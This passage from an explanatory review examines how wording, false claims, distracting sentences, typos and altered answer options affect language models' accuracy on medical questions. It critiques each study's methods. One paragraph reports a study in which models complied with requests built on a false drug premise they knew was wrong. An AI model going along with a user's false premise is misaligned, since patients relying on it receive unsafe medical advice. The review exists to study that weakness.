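| Answer options shown | 3.1 | 25.3 | +22.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 | +3.9 |
| Test results and vital signs removed | 11.6 | 3.0 | −8.6 | 6.3 | 3.4 | −2.9 |
| Symptom history removed | 24.6 | 2.7 | −21.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 | −2.6 |

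Li and colleagues describe the effects of tone as smaller than the others but still meaningful, which probably overstates them. The results have no row for a repeat run of the unchanged question, and at a temperature of 0.7 a model will switch some of its answers anyway. Sampling noise alone switches as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the two tone rows are close to that. Most of the 13% to 15% of answers that switched would probably have switched without any change of tone.

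The anxious version also doesn't sound much like an anxious patient. Its extra sentence reports in the third person that the patient is extremely worried and believes the situation is urgent, as a nurse might. In the printed example, the question has also changed from "What is the most likely diagnosis?" to "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", although no options follow. The first-person version is closer to real use. Li and colleagues collected 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service, and 99.6% were in the first person. Exam questions almost never are, so it is reassuring that rewriting them in the first person lowered scores by half a point or less.

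Hiding the answer options lowered the score by 22.2 points on MedQA and 3.9 on MedXpertQA. The MedQA drop was about 18 times the drop from adding the anxious sentence. Some of the gain from seeing the options comes from lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among six options (the number in the printed example) whenever it didn't know the answer, its MedQA score would rise from 59.9% to about 67%. The remaining 15 points or so must come from the help that the options give. With the options visible, the model can recognize a diagnosis it wouldn't otherwise have named, rule out the alternatives, and avoid a vague answer, such as "leukemia," that a marker might reject when the key is "acute myelogenous leukemia."

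Unlike a typo, a list of options narrows the diagnosis to a few candidates, so it isn't a non-clinical feature in the same sense. Patients don't supply such a list, so the 82.1% that GPT-4.1-mini scored with the options is the wrong estimate of how well a chatbot would diagnose them. The error is larger than any change of tone in this experiment could explain.

GPT-4.1-mini scored only 23.2% on MedXpertQA with the options, so it had little knowledge that they could help it use. The smaller gap on that benchmark therefore doesn't show that options matter less on hard questions in general.

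### Everyday words and false claims in public-health questions

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, July 2026) directly compares everyday wording with false information. It tested four small models from 2023 to 2025 (Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano) on 100 questions from each of three sources. PubMedQA has yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, MedQA has medical exam questions, and the third source has tweets to classify as for, against or neutral toward COVID-19 vaccines.

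For the everyday version, the researchers replaced medical terms in the question with lay terms from a health vocabulary dictionary. For the false-claim version, they put a piece of health misinformation before the question and labelled it as unsupported by evidence. On average, everyday wording lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and false claims lowered it by 7.2, but the effects varied widely between tasks.

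| Task | Everyday wording (points) | False claim added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | −1.5 | −5.8 |
| MedQA | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| Vaccine tweets | −0.5 | −12.3 |

Most of the 7.2 points come from the tweet task, in which the model had to identify the attitude of a short text. The false claim also expressed an attitude, so a model could blend the two texts without treating the claim as true. In one example, the tweet expresses hope that something will turn out better than expected, and the added claim is that natural immunity always beats vaccination. All four models misread the tweet once the claim was added. On the two question-answering tasks alone, false claims lowered scores by 4.6 points and everyday wording by 1.9, a narrower gap than in the overall results.

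A program chose each false claim by its word overlap with the question, so some claims had nothing to do with the case. One question about whether men and women differ in survival after lung cancer surgery came with a claim about intensive care triage, and three models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe." An unrelated true sentence might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

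The results are also uncertain because each task has only 100 questions, so a 2-point loss for one model means two more wrong answers. In Zhao and Yang's table, the confidence intervals for the original and false-claim versions overlap for all three models other than Mistral, although they write that the intervals don't overlap. Because both versions use the same questions, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

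Everyday wording can still lead to wrong answers in particular cases. In one MedQA question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the rewriting replaced the names of the laboratory tests, and two of the four models switched to a wrong answer. Zhao and Yang attribute this to a broken link between the terms in the question and those in the options. When a lay term is less precise than the one it replaces, the rewriting also removes clinical information.

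### Why a false claim is a different kind of change

Typos and first-person grammar give no information about the disease, so they should not change the answer. But a claim could be true, so a sensible reader has to decide how much to trust its source.

Suppose again that the patient who is suddenly short of breath has a 20% chance of a clot in the lung. The patient adds, "My doctor says it isn't a clot." Suppose doctors say this to 90% of such patients who have no clot and, by mistake, to 20% of those who have one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a clot, which were 1 to 4, by 20/90, so the chance falls to about 5%. A model should therefore treat a clot as less likely, but still recommend a scan if scans are worth doing above a 2% chance. If the same reassurance came from a stranger online who says it to everyone, the two percentages would be equal and the odds wouldn't change.

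Wording of this kind should also change the reply in ways that a typo should not. For example, a good answer to someone who repeats a dangerous rumor corrects the rumor. Counting every altered answer as a failure would penalize some good replies, so a fair test has to check whether the medical conclusion is still right. Li and colleagues and Zhao and Yang check this against answer keys. Yun and colleagues measure only agreement, which is a drawback for their templates about friends and doctors.

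False claims also test whether a model will contradict the user, which is a different skill from knowing the facts. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave five leading models of the time requests based on a false premise about equivalent drugs. The models knew enough to spot the error but complied in up to 100% of cases. Telling them they could refuse and reminding them to recall the facts before answering improved the results, so their readiness to go along with requests caused much of the failure.

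The way a user presents the claim matters too. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, added incorrect outside opinions to medical questions. Confident assertions harmed the models' answers more than hedged ones, and opinions from experienced clinicians harmed them more than opinions from novices. Giving more weight to an experienced clinician is reasonable up to a point, but a confident tone is a weaker reason, since people can be sure and wrong. Some open models scored higher with certain misleading prompts, but only because the prompt mentioned one of the answer options and the models tended to choose it. The gain disappeared once the researchers removed the mention.

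### One false recommendation in three kinds of text

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the biggest test of false medical claims, with 20 open and commercial models and more than 3.4 million prompts (*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026).

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary, describes the three kinds of text. The first was a set of real hospital discharge notes, and two physicians had inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. The second was a set of 140 health rumors that physicians had picked from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third was a set of invented vignettes that two physicians had checked, and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives their number as 300. The researchers asked the models to judge whether each text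 was medically correct, once with a neutral prompt and then with prompts built on ten kinds of bad argument, such as an appeal to popularity ("everyone agrees") or to authority.

The models accepted the false content in 50,108 of 158,000 cases (31.7%) with the neutral prompt, according to ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Acceptance was highest for the discharge notes, at almost 47% according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, and much lower for the social media posts and vignettes. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many texts of each kind the researchers included.

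Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in a statement quoted by Reuters in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that current systems can treat confident medical language as "true by default." The comparison between the three kinds of text can't establish this, though it may be right, because the false claims differed along with the style. The fabricated advice in the notes included drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus, avoiding citrus before laboratory tests and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. The forum rumors included putting garlic in the rectum. A model's training data may have included such rumors many times, along with rebuttals, but never the fabricated advice. Some of that advice also sounds harmless enough that a tired doctor might miss it. Isolating the effect of style would require putting the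 same false claim into a discharge note and a forum post.

The bad arguments give a cleaner comparison because only the prompt changed. Most of them lowered acceptance, and the appeal to popularity cut it from 31.7% to 11.9%. Only the appeal to authority and the slippery slope, which warns that one step will lead to disaster, raised it overall. Science-Based Medicine describes the authority version as advice from "a senior doctor," which fits what Lim and colleagues found about experienced clinicians. Leading language can therefore raise or lower acceptance, and an obviously manipulative prompt may lower it.

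Acceptance of the false content also varied with model size. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of it on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%, with exceptions in both groups. This is a reason for caution about the 7.2 points in the public-health benchmark, where three of the four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the fourth is the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

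### How the effects compare

The studies used different models and questions, and Yun and colleagues measured agreement instead of accuracy, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Change | Study | What fell | Size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Li and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Worry and urgency added | Li and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Everyday terms | Zhao and Yang | Accuracy | 1.4 |
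| One leading question | Yun and colleagues | Agreement | 3.0 |
| Leading conversation of four turns | Yun and colleagues | Agreement | 7.7 |
| False claim in the prompt | Zhao and Yang | Accuracy | 7.2 |
| User's mistaken opinion | Li and colleagues | Accuracy | 2.9 to 10.7 |
| Answer options hidden | Li and colleagues | Accuracy | 3.9 to 22.2 |

Writing the question in the first person, adding a sentence of worry or using everyday vocabulary has little effect here. A single leading question has a somewhat larger effect, though still smaller than the ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. Performance drops more when the user supplies false information or the question omits the exam's answer choices, both of which change the information the model has.

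The small effects were found with exam questions and trial abstracts, which contain nearly everything a model needs, so a change of tone is unlikely to change the answer. Decisions about whether to see a doctor are often closer calls, and the uncertain and colorful rewrites in the 2025 MIT experiment had larger effects on them. Those rewrites also altered more of the text, which may partly explain the difference. When Li and colleagues removed emotion, guesses and clutter from real patients' questions before the models answered, the models' lists of possible diagnoses changed noticeably.

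Real patients also leave out information. When Li and colleagues removed the symptom history from the MedQA cases, accuracy fell by 21.9 points, almost as much as when they hid the answer options. Yun and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which models performed worse when members of the public used them, and they suspect that vague or incomplete questions were the cause. Forgetting to mention an earlier stroke or a current medication may worsen the advice much more than writing "womb cancer", which has little effect.

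## Irrelevant sentences and noisy text added to medical questions

Real consultations contain small talk, family news and half-heard words, which are rare in exam questions. Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT’s medical counsel?*, asked whether small talk changes a model's answers. Other researchers have since added irrelevant sentences to medical questions or corrupted the text.

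Adding irrelevant text to a message and damaging its existing text test different abilities. If the patient with the swollen calf mentions that a neighbor's dog has a heart murmur, the message still contains every fact that matters and the model only has to ignore that detail. A loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the model used something it should have ignored. If the words "after a long flight" go missing, a doctor would also think a clot less likely, so a change in advice could be reasonable, and a loss of accuracy may only mean that the information was gone. Typing errors fall in between, because they remove a fact only if the reader can't work out the original word.

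### Distracting sentences made from wrong answers

The best-known test of added sentences is MedDistractQA, a set of MedQA exam questions with a distracting sentence added to each. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and reports results for 29 models. GPT-4o wrote each added sentence using a medical term from one of the question's wrong answer options, without saying anything about the patient's health. In the "nonliteral" set, the term has a nonmedical meaning, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." In the "bystander" set, a person or animal other than the patient has the condition, as in "My aunt's fish had a heart attack."

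One of the original questions describes a 46-year-old man lying on the floor outside his apartment. He is drowsy, smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. His reflexes are weak, his pupils and heart tracing are normal, and his blood alcohol is 0.04%. The question asks whether the most likely cause is low blood sugar, alcohol, cannabis or benzodiazepines (sedatives). Benzodiazepines fit best because the alcohol level is too low to explain his condition.

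The MedDistractQA version is identical except for one sentence added just before the question, which says that the patient's aunt has a friend who "often carries candy in her bag because she experiences low blood sugar levels." GPT-4o chose low blood sugar and cited the candy as support. The case doesn't give the man's blood sugar, so it doesn't rule out that answer, but the friend's candy is not evidence for it.

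Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points on the nonliteral questions and by 1.3 to 17.9 on the bystander questions, depending on the model. The eight proprietary models lost an average of 3.8 points on the nonliteral questions and 3.7 on the bystander questions. The 18 general open models lost 10.9 and 10.6, and the three medical ones 10.0 and 9.0. Models with higher scores on the original questions tended to lose less, and the most robust were reasoning models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.

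In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight open models from 2024 and 2025, running one of them both with and without its reasoning mode. They also wrote a harder set of questions, shown in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA (%) | Loss on MedDistractQA (points) | Loss on the harder set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0 | 10.3 | 23.8 |
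| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 13.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 77.5 | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 51.5 | 12.1 | 22.4 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.4 | 12.1 | 27.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 7.5 | 20.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3 | 8.1 | 21.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, reasoning) | 74.6 | 9.1 | 19.5 |

Turning on reasoning mode reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy loss on MedDistractQA from 13.1 points to 7.5. With reasoning mode off, asking the model to think step by step raised its accuracy, but the distracting sentences still lowered it by 12 points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect in the 2025 study and changed accuracy on MedDistractQA by at most about a point in the 2026 study.

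### Why the sentences work as hints

MedDistractQA measures more than distraction, because each added sentence points to a particular wrong answer. In another question, a six-year-old boy has red urine and pain when urinating, and the added sentence is a joke about a novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, though it noted that this virus doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

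Students might also be misled by an irrelevant sentence. Exam writers usually include a detail for a reason, so students may look for a purpose in a strange one. A model that has seen thousands of exam questions may have learned the same habit. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack human clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information, but they did not test any clinicians.

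To make the hints stronger in the harder set, Hong and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, write eight candidate sentences for each wrong option in each question. They kept the one that pulled that model furthest from the right answer. The 20 to 30 points that the other models lost are therefore a worst case, and little can be inferred from them about the effect of an ordinary stray remark. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and judged that none of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

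The same researchers also added sentences that pointed to the correct option. Four models averaged about 65% on the original questions, 40.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong answer, and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. The models were treating an irrelevant mention of an option as evidence for it. Lim and colleagues similarly found that some open models tended to choose whichever option a misleading prompt mentioned.

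An irrelevant sentence about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led Llama-3.1-8B to choose "teardrop cells" as its answer to a question about blood cells. The model's written reasoning identified the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

### Everyday details without answer options

*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 512 diagnosis questions from MedQA, with the answer options removed so that the models had to name the disease themselves. In one version, the researchers scattered ten sentences about the patient's hobbies, work or home life through each case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these sentences, which didn't point to an answer. In another version, the researchers replaced common terms with the abbreviations doctors use in notes. In a third, Claude rewrote the case informally,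 with filler such as "uh" and "you know."

The table gives the change in accuracy in points, averaged over three runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

| Model | Ten everyday sentences | Abbreviations | Informal rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.4* | −3.0* | −3.4* |
| MedGemma 4B | −6.5* | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | −5.6* | −3.6* | −3.1* |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.8* | −3.9* | −3.3* |
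| Llama 4 Scout | −3.5* | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −3.3* | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | −2.4 | −3.1* | −3.6* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.1 |

None of the changes significantly lowered the scores of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Gpt-oss-120b lost about two points with each change, which might be a small real effect. But all three comparisons use the same baseline, so a slightly lucky score on the original cases would produce the same pattern.

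Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison of the kinds of added text.

| Text added to the question | Change in accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (points) |
|---|---|
| Blank space as long as ten sentences | +0.1 |
| One everyday sentence | −3.5 |
| Ten everyday sentences in one block | −5.9 |
| Ten everyday sentences scattered through the case | −9.4 |
| One MedDistractQA sentence | −7.2 |
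| One sentence from the harder set | −21.1 |

Adding blank space had no effect, so the extra length isn't the problem. One sentence that mentions a wrong answer lowered the score about twice as much as one everyday sentence, and a sentence selected to mislead lowered it about six times as much. These comparisons are imperfect because the last two rows come from multiple-choice questions, where the model started from a higher score and could match the hint to an option. The other rows are closer to patients' messages, which don't include answer options.

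Models can mistake an everyday detail for a diagnostic clue. In one case, a 61-year-old man develops kidney failure and purplish, mottled feet two weeks after doctors put a stent in a heart artery. The procedure had probably released cholesterol crystals into his blood. An added sentence says that he recently renovated his kitchen and chose granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, and blamed silica from the granite. Gpt-oss-120b's answer dismissed the renovation as irrelevant and gave the right diagnosis. Granite contains silica, and breathing silica dust raises the risk of scleroderma, but the man had only picked the countertops and nothing suggests that he cut them. A clinician reviewed the added sentences for 51 of the 512 cases and found none that mattered medically, but the other cases may contain similarly misleading details.

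### Irrelevant text and models from 2026

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested nine open models, including the 2026 releases Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. The models read 1,050 published case reports one observation at a time, and after each observation they could wait or commit to a diagnosis.

In one experiment, researchers inserted clinically irrelevant text into one copy of a case and repeated an earlier finding in another. Neither change added clinical information, but the model's next response differed between the two copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. This is evidence that some 2026 models still react to text without diagnostic value. It doesn't show how much irrelevant text alone matters, because both copies were altered and a model might read a repeated finding as a sign that the symptom came back. It also doesn't show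 how many of the differences were errors. The models' answers were generally unstable in this setting, where reordering the early observations alone changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the final outcomes.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on the closed flagship models of 2026. The closed models of early 2025 lost under four points on average, even when the added sentences were built from wrong answers, and stronger models lost less. If that pattern has held, today's flagships probably lose little, but this is an extrapolation.

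### Typos, sound-alikes and missing words

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested three kinds of noise: misspellings, homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel") and deleted words. The noise affected only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each kind had a low, medium and high level. The low level was 10% for all three, and the high level was 50% for misspellings and deletions and 30% for homophones.

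The models were an OpenAI GPT model (the article's main text doesn't give the version), a Llama model, and BlueBERT, a small biomedical model that Joshi trained on each of its tasks. The three tasks were to identify the emotion in a tweet, sort medical abstracts into three disease categories, and answer a question about a clinical note. BlueBERT didn't do the third task.

A result counted as stable if performance fell by less than 5% of its original value. The table shows how many results were stable or better.

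| Task | GPT | BlueBERT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets | 8 of 36 | 16 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Category of medical abstracts | 28 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Questions about clinical notes | 16 of 27 | – | 21 of 27 |

In total, 151 of 270 results (56%) were stable or better, and Joshi concludes that the models are notably robust. But the 270 results come from only 72 conditions, because each set of answers counts once for each of three or four measures, such as accuracy and precision. The 5% margin for stability is also generous, since the proprietary models' average loss of 3.8 points on MedDistractQA would count as stable for any model with a baseline above 76%.

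Performance fell by more than half in 15 of the 270 results. Twelve of these were for GPT, and none were on the questions about clinical notes. In the count of 72 conditions, only deleted words caused collapses, four in 24 conditions. Misspellings and homophones caused none, and performance was stable or better in most of their results.

The printed example suggests why deletion is so harmful. The original question asks how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus," the yellowing of the whites of the eyes. The version with deletions drops "icterus," so no reader could reliably tell which symptom the question is about. The misspelled version of the same sentence, with "affec" and "dicsharge," is still easy to read.

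Some of the improvements are also questionable. One abstract about gallbladder cancer has the gold label "digestive system disease," but the model originally classified it as a neoplasm, meaning a tumor. When noise damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer," the model gave the expected label. Gallbladder cancer belongs in both categories, so the model's score improved only because the noise hid the most important fact in the text.

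### Two tests of older models

In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 3,600 sets of patient stories, each with a clear, a rambling and a very rambling version. They trained three small, older models on the clear text and tested them on all three versions. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the clear stories to 86.7% on the rambling ones and 79.2% on the very rambling ones. Flan-T5's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 92.5% and then 87.1%. ClinicalBERT's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 83.8%, then rose to 86.2% on the very rambling stories.

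Some of that loss may come from changes to the medical content. In the printed example, a patient with psoriasis reports sensitive skin and dented nails. The most rambling version adds itching, hives, pollen and a new cat, all of which suggest an allergy. The models also learned only from clear text, so the test is weak evidence about chatbots trained on millions of informal posts.

In June 2026, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* tested how changes in vocabulary and sentence structure affected five models' answers to 100 exam questions. Its conclusion reports a small drop in accuracy, from 98–99% on the original questions to 94–95% after changes in sentence structure, but these figures match the results it labels "response rate," the share of valid answers. The software that reworded the questions replaced "auscultation," which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope,"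 so not every rewrite kept the meaning. The models included GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, which are years out of date, so the results are weak evidence about present systems.

### The conflict over typos

Joshi's finding that misspellings do little harm conflicts with the 2025 MIT experiment, in which typos changed advice about self-management 7 points more often than sampling noise did. Differences in the amount of noise, the models, the scoring and the task could explain the conflict.

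The amount of noise can't explain the difference between the MIT and Joshi results. The MIT team changed 3% of letters, which alters about one word in seven if words average five letters. Joshi's lowest noise level seems to alter about one word in ten, but the higher levels alter far more words than the MIT team did.

The choice of models is also a weak explanation for the different results. GPT-4 was one of the four models in the MIT experiment, and *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4's score for answering biomedical questions stayed at 0.84 out of 1 even with three wrong characters.

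Scoring explains more of the difference between the two studies. The MIT figure measures consistency, while Joshi measured average performance. The two studies largely agree on accuracy, since altering the patient messages left the MIT models' overall score about the same.

The task probably matters most. A model can correctly sort an abstract about heart disease even after several words are damaged, because the abstract mentions the heart many times. None of Joshi's tasks involved the less clear-cut decision of whether a patient should see a doctor.

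These explanations don't cover the other half of the MIT experiment, in which seven kinds of change, including typos, lowered diagnostic accuracy on exam-style cases by 5 to 9 points. Cai and colleagues also used MedQA cases without answer options, but abbreviations and informal rewriting lowered the accuracy of nine models by only about 2 points on average. This difference weakens one possible explanation for the MIT losses, that the models had memorized the original questions. If models depended on the exact wording, rewriting nearly every sentence should have lowered accuracy more than a few typos did, but no model lost more than 3.6 points from the rewriting. Running the MIT typos on Cai's 512 cases, with the same models and a repeat run of the originals, would show whether the larger loss comes from the typos or from the MIT test setup.

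## Exam questions with the correct answer replaced by "None of the other answers"

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, August 2025) left the text of each case unchanged and replaced only the correct answer in the list with "None of the other answers". Press reports presented the study as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Scores fell a long way, but the altered questions are also harder.

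### The swap and the scores

The Stanford researchers sampled 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers." In their printed example, the correct option was "Reassurance," meaning that the patient needs an explanation and no treatment. A clinician then confirmed that the new option was the right choice in 68 of the questions.

Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered the 68 questions in both versions. The prompts asked for a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models.

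| Model | Right answers, original (of 68) | Right answers, altered (of 68) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.18 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 33.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 36.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.24 |

The model names here follow the article's results text. The article's table numbers the models from 1 to 6 by the size of the fall, so reading it with the numbering from the methods section mixes up three of them. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports falls of 36.8 points for GPT-4o and 26.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is what that mix-up produces. A later test supports the results text. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, gave GPT-4o 400 MedQA questions with three wrong options each. It scored 88.2%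 on the originals and 59.0% on the altered ones, close to the 88.2% and 61.8% in the table above.

On the altered questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 11 wrong and Llama got 39 wrong. The article also mistakenly describes the drop in each model's score as the number of questions it got wrong. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* repeated this mistake, reporting six wrong answers for DeepSeek and 26 for Llama.

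Each of the 68 questions is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the smaller drops in accuracy are uncertain. The published confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. This interval is slightly off, because every bound in the table is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests that the researchers calculated the intervals on 74 questions rather than 68.

The article calls DeepSeek-R1's fall statistically significant, but this depends on how many questions the model lost and how many it gained, which the article doesn't report. The researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions whose result changed. If the model lost six questions and gained none, the exact version of the test gives a *p*-value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it lost seven and gained one, the *p*-value is 0.07. The researchers also didn't rerun the original questions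 to measure sampling noise. The other four models lost between 18 and 26 questions each, which is far too many for chance to explain.

### From lower scores to pattern matching

Bedi and colleagues argue that the swap leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasons through a question should score the same on both versions. A lower score on the altered version would suggest that the model relies on patterns in its training data. All six models scored lower on it, and the researchers conclude that these systems are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

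Both versions describe the same patient, but the altered question requires a model to reject all the other answers, rather than only find the best one on the list.

Suppose the wrong options in the "Reassurance" question were a blood test, a scan and a drug (these are invented). A doctor who thinks the blood test would be harmless and slightly useful can still see that reassurance is better, and gets the original question right. When "None of the other answers" replaces "Reassurance", the same doctor has to decide whether a harmless, slightly useful test counts as wrong.

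According to *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, "none of the above" causes problems when a question calls for judgment and its options are not absolutely true or false. If that option is the right answer, test-takers have to compare each of the others with "the universe of unlisted options." Questions about the next step in a patient's care often call for such judgment.

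The clinician's check removed 32 of the 100 questions, presumably those in which another option was still defensible. But the article mentions only one clinician, who was confirming an intended answer, which is easier than choosing it from a list. If five of the remaining 68 questions also had a second defensible answer, that alone could lower a model's accuracy by 7 percentage points, which is most of DeepSeek-R1's drop.

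But ambiguous questions probably don't explain the larger falls. Guo and colleagues don't report having a clinician check their questions, so their set should contain more ambiguous ones. Yet GPT-4o's score fell by similar amounts on both sets, 29 points on theirs and 26 on the checked one.

### The arithmetic of rejecting every option

Suppose that a model correctly rejects a wrong option 90% of the time and that its mistakes on different options are independent. With three wrong options, it rejects all of them in

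0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

of cases, so it scores about 73% on the altered questions.

In the other 27% of cases, at least one wrong option looks acceptable. The original version also lists the right answer, and if the model picks it in three quarters of those cases, it scores 73% plus three quarters of 27%, or about 93%. Replacing the right answer would then lower the score by 20 points, to 73%, without any change in how the model reasons.

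The formula also gives the rejection rate that would produce each model's score on the altered questions, assuming three wrong options per question. DeepSeek-R1 would need to reject each wrong option 94% of the time, o3-mini 93%, GPT-4o 85%, Claude 84%, Gemini 79% and Llama 75%. These rates are much closer together than the scores because the formula cubes the rejection rate.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of wrong options from one to four, which makes it possible to test this arithmetic. They told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table shows the percentage of MedQA questions that GPT-5.2 (late 2025) and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (2024) answered correctly.

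| Wrong options | GPT-5.2, original | GPT-5.2, altered | Predicted by a 90% rejection rate | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 65.0 |

GPT-5.2's scores on the altered questions are all within two points of the prediction. This is closer than expected, since each score comes from 400 questions and chance alone could move it by up to about 5 points.

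This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 judges the options one at a time. A model that only matched patterns could also score lower when the right answer is removed, and lower still as the list grows, because each extra wrong option is another chance for something to look familiar.

Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, whatever the number of wrong options. A better explanation than sound reasoning is that it readily chooses "None of the above". The reasoning of Bedi and colleagues would imply that this small model reasons more soundly than GPT-5.2, which is implausible. "None of the above" is the correct answer to every altered question, so a program that always chose it would score 100% without reading the case. Any leaning toward or away from that option therefore changes the score, regardless of the model's medical knowledge.

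A fairer test would mix altered questions with questions in which "None of the other answers" is a wrong option. A model would then lose points for choosing that option either too often or too rarely.

The models' written reasoning could also help to separate the explanations. If a model wrote that the patient needed only reassurance, but chose the closest option because reassurance wasn't listed, it got the medicine right and mishandled the list. Arguing that the patient needed a drug would instead be a medical error. Bedi and colleagues had the reasoning from all six models but report only the scores.

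Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" keeps a model from recognizing it on the list, but leaves the wrong answers in place. Hiding the answer options, which lowered GPT-4.1-mini's MedQA score by 22 points, also keeps the model from recognizing the correct answer.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinical practice, where novel presentations are common. Those are the scores of Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the six models. The altered questions also don't describe novel patients, since only the last answer option is new. The result is more relevant to a doctor who asks whether a patient has one of three diseases when the patient has a fourth. A model that picks one of the three would do harm, however well it handled the original case.

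### Where the method came from

Kadavath and colleagues examined how "none of the above" options affect language models in 2022. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports the same swap on subsets of two benchmarks, one general and one from Indian medical entrance exams. All the models except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently failed to choose the new option. The explanation in the paper's title fits the argument above, since a model that picks the least incorrect option can do well on an ordinary exam but will fail once the correct answer is removed.

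Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco turned the swap into a general method in *None of the Others* (February 2025), which the Stanford team cites. They applied it to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 previously unpublished university entrance questions. Both sets were in English and Spanish.

They report each fall as a percentage of the original score, so their figures look larger than those from Stanford. The average fall across 16 models was 57% on MMLU in English and 50% on the private questions. The table also gives some of the MMLU results in points.

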